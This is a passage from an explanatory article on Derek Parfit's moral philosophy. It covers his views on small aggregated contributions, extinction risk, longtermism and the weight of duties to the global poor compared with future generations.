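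Small contributions can add up, as they do in the reactor example. In the EAGxOxford talk, Parfit imagined a million people who can each give either one person an extra year of life or a million people an extra minute each. If they all choose the minutes, every recipient gains nearly two years. Donors who reduce extinction risk are in a similar position. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that one gift of $10,000 lowers the risk from AI by only one in ten billion, but a million such gifts at the same rate would lower it by one in 10,000. In Bostrom's most extreme case, each action lowers the risk by 10⁻²⁰, so a trillion actions would lower it by only one in 100 million. Parfit's reasoning therefore supports giving by ordinary donors far better than it supports Bostrom's case.

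In the first volume of *On What Matters*, which Beard and Kaczmarek quote, Parfit later wrote that people might have reasons to be risk-averse and to give "somewhat greater weight" to avoiding the worst outcomes. Pettigrew's argument for preferring extinction requires giving far more weight to avoiding such outcomes.

Parfit's belief that the best things outrank any amount of lesser goods creates a different problem, because it might imply that the slightest chance of saving art and science outweighs any benefit to people alive today. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest a way to avoid this implication. As the chance of saving the best things shrinks, the gamble becomes only roughly comparable with a guaranteed gain in well-being, so choosing the guaranteed gain would not be worse. They present this as a promising idea that needs more work, and Parfit did not propose it himself.

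### Was Parfit a longtermist?

There is strong evidence that Parfit was a longtermist, if longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. He wrote in two books that the survival of humanity is what now matters most, and he thought a life counts no less because it comes later. He also influenced the movement directly. His biographer and former student David Edmonds told Yeoh (2023), in the interview *David Edmonds*, that Giving What We Can's pledge to give a tenth of one's income to help others was originally about global poverty. Parfit wanted members to be free to support causes that help people not yet born, and the wording soon changed. Edmonds considers that the beginning of longtermism.

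Parfit's remarks about poverty are the best evidence on the other side. In the third volume of *On What Matters*, just before he turns to human survival, he compares rich people who see nothing wrong with how they treat the poorest to slave owners who thought they were justified. According to the EA Forum, he praised groups that relieve the suffering of the world's two billion poorest people at an Oxford Union event for Giving What We Can. He called this "the greatest moral problem" that rich people are likely to face in their lives.

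Parfit's reason for giving aid makes it harder to justify putting future people ahead of the poor. He wrote that rich people's wealth is only legally theirs, that the poorest have much stronger moral claims to some of it, and that the rich ought to transfer to them at least a tenth of what they inherit or earn. He therefore didn't see aid as generosity. If that money in a sense already belongs to the poor, its holders can't spend it on future people just because it would do more good there. But by Edmonds's account, Parfit was willing to let people who had pledged a tenth spend part of it on future generations, so he can't have applied the point very strictly.

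In the 2017 article, Parfit also found it fairly plausible that people sometimes ought to give a smaller benefit to someone alive now instead of a greater benefit to future people. He compared this to saving one's own child instead of several strangers. In his example, we could either give one more year of life to a man of 70 who is about to die, or cause someone who will live to 80 to be born instead of a different person who will live to 60. The extra 20 years would make the outcome better, but it may still be right to save the man.

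Greaves and MacAskill's strong longtermism, at least as a claim about what people ought to do, allows little of this. Parfit might have agreed with them about extinction, where the difference in benefits is far greater than 20 years against one. He warned in the same article that if every generation favoured its own members, people might "together wreck the Earth". But he never said how much greater the benefit to future people must be before it takes priority.

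Parfit's two judgements are compatible, because what matters most for humanity as a whole need not be the duty that a particular rich person is most likely to neglect. He regretted saying so little about what matters in *On What Matters*. He hoped to say more in a fourth volume on practical questions, including poverty and existential risk, but died before he could write it.
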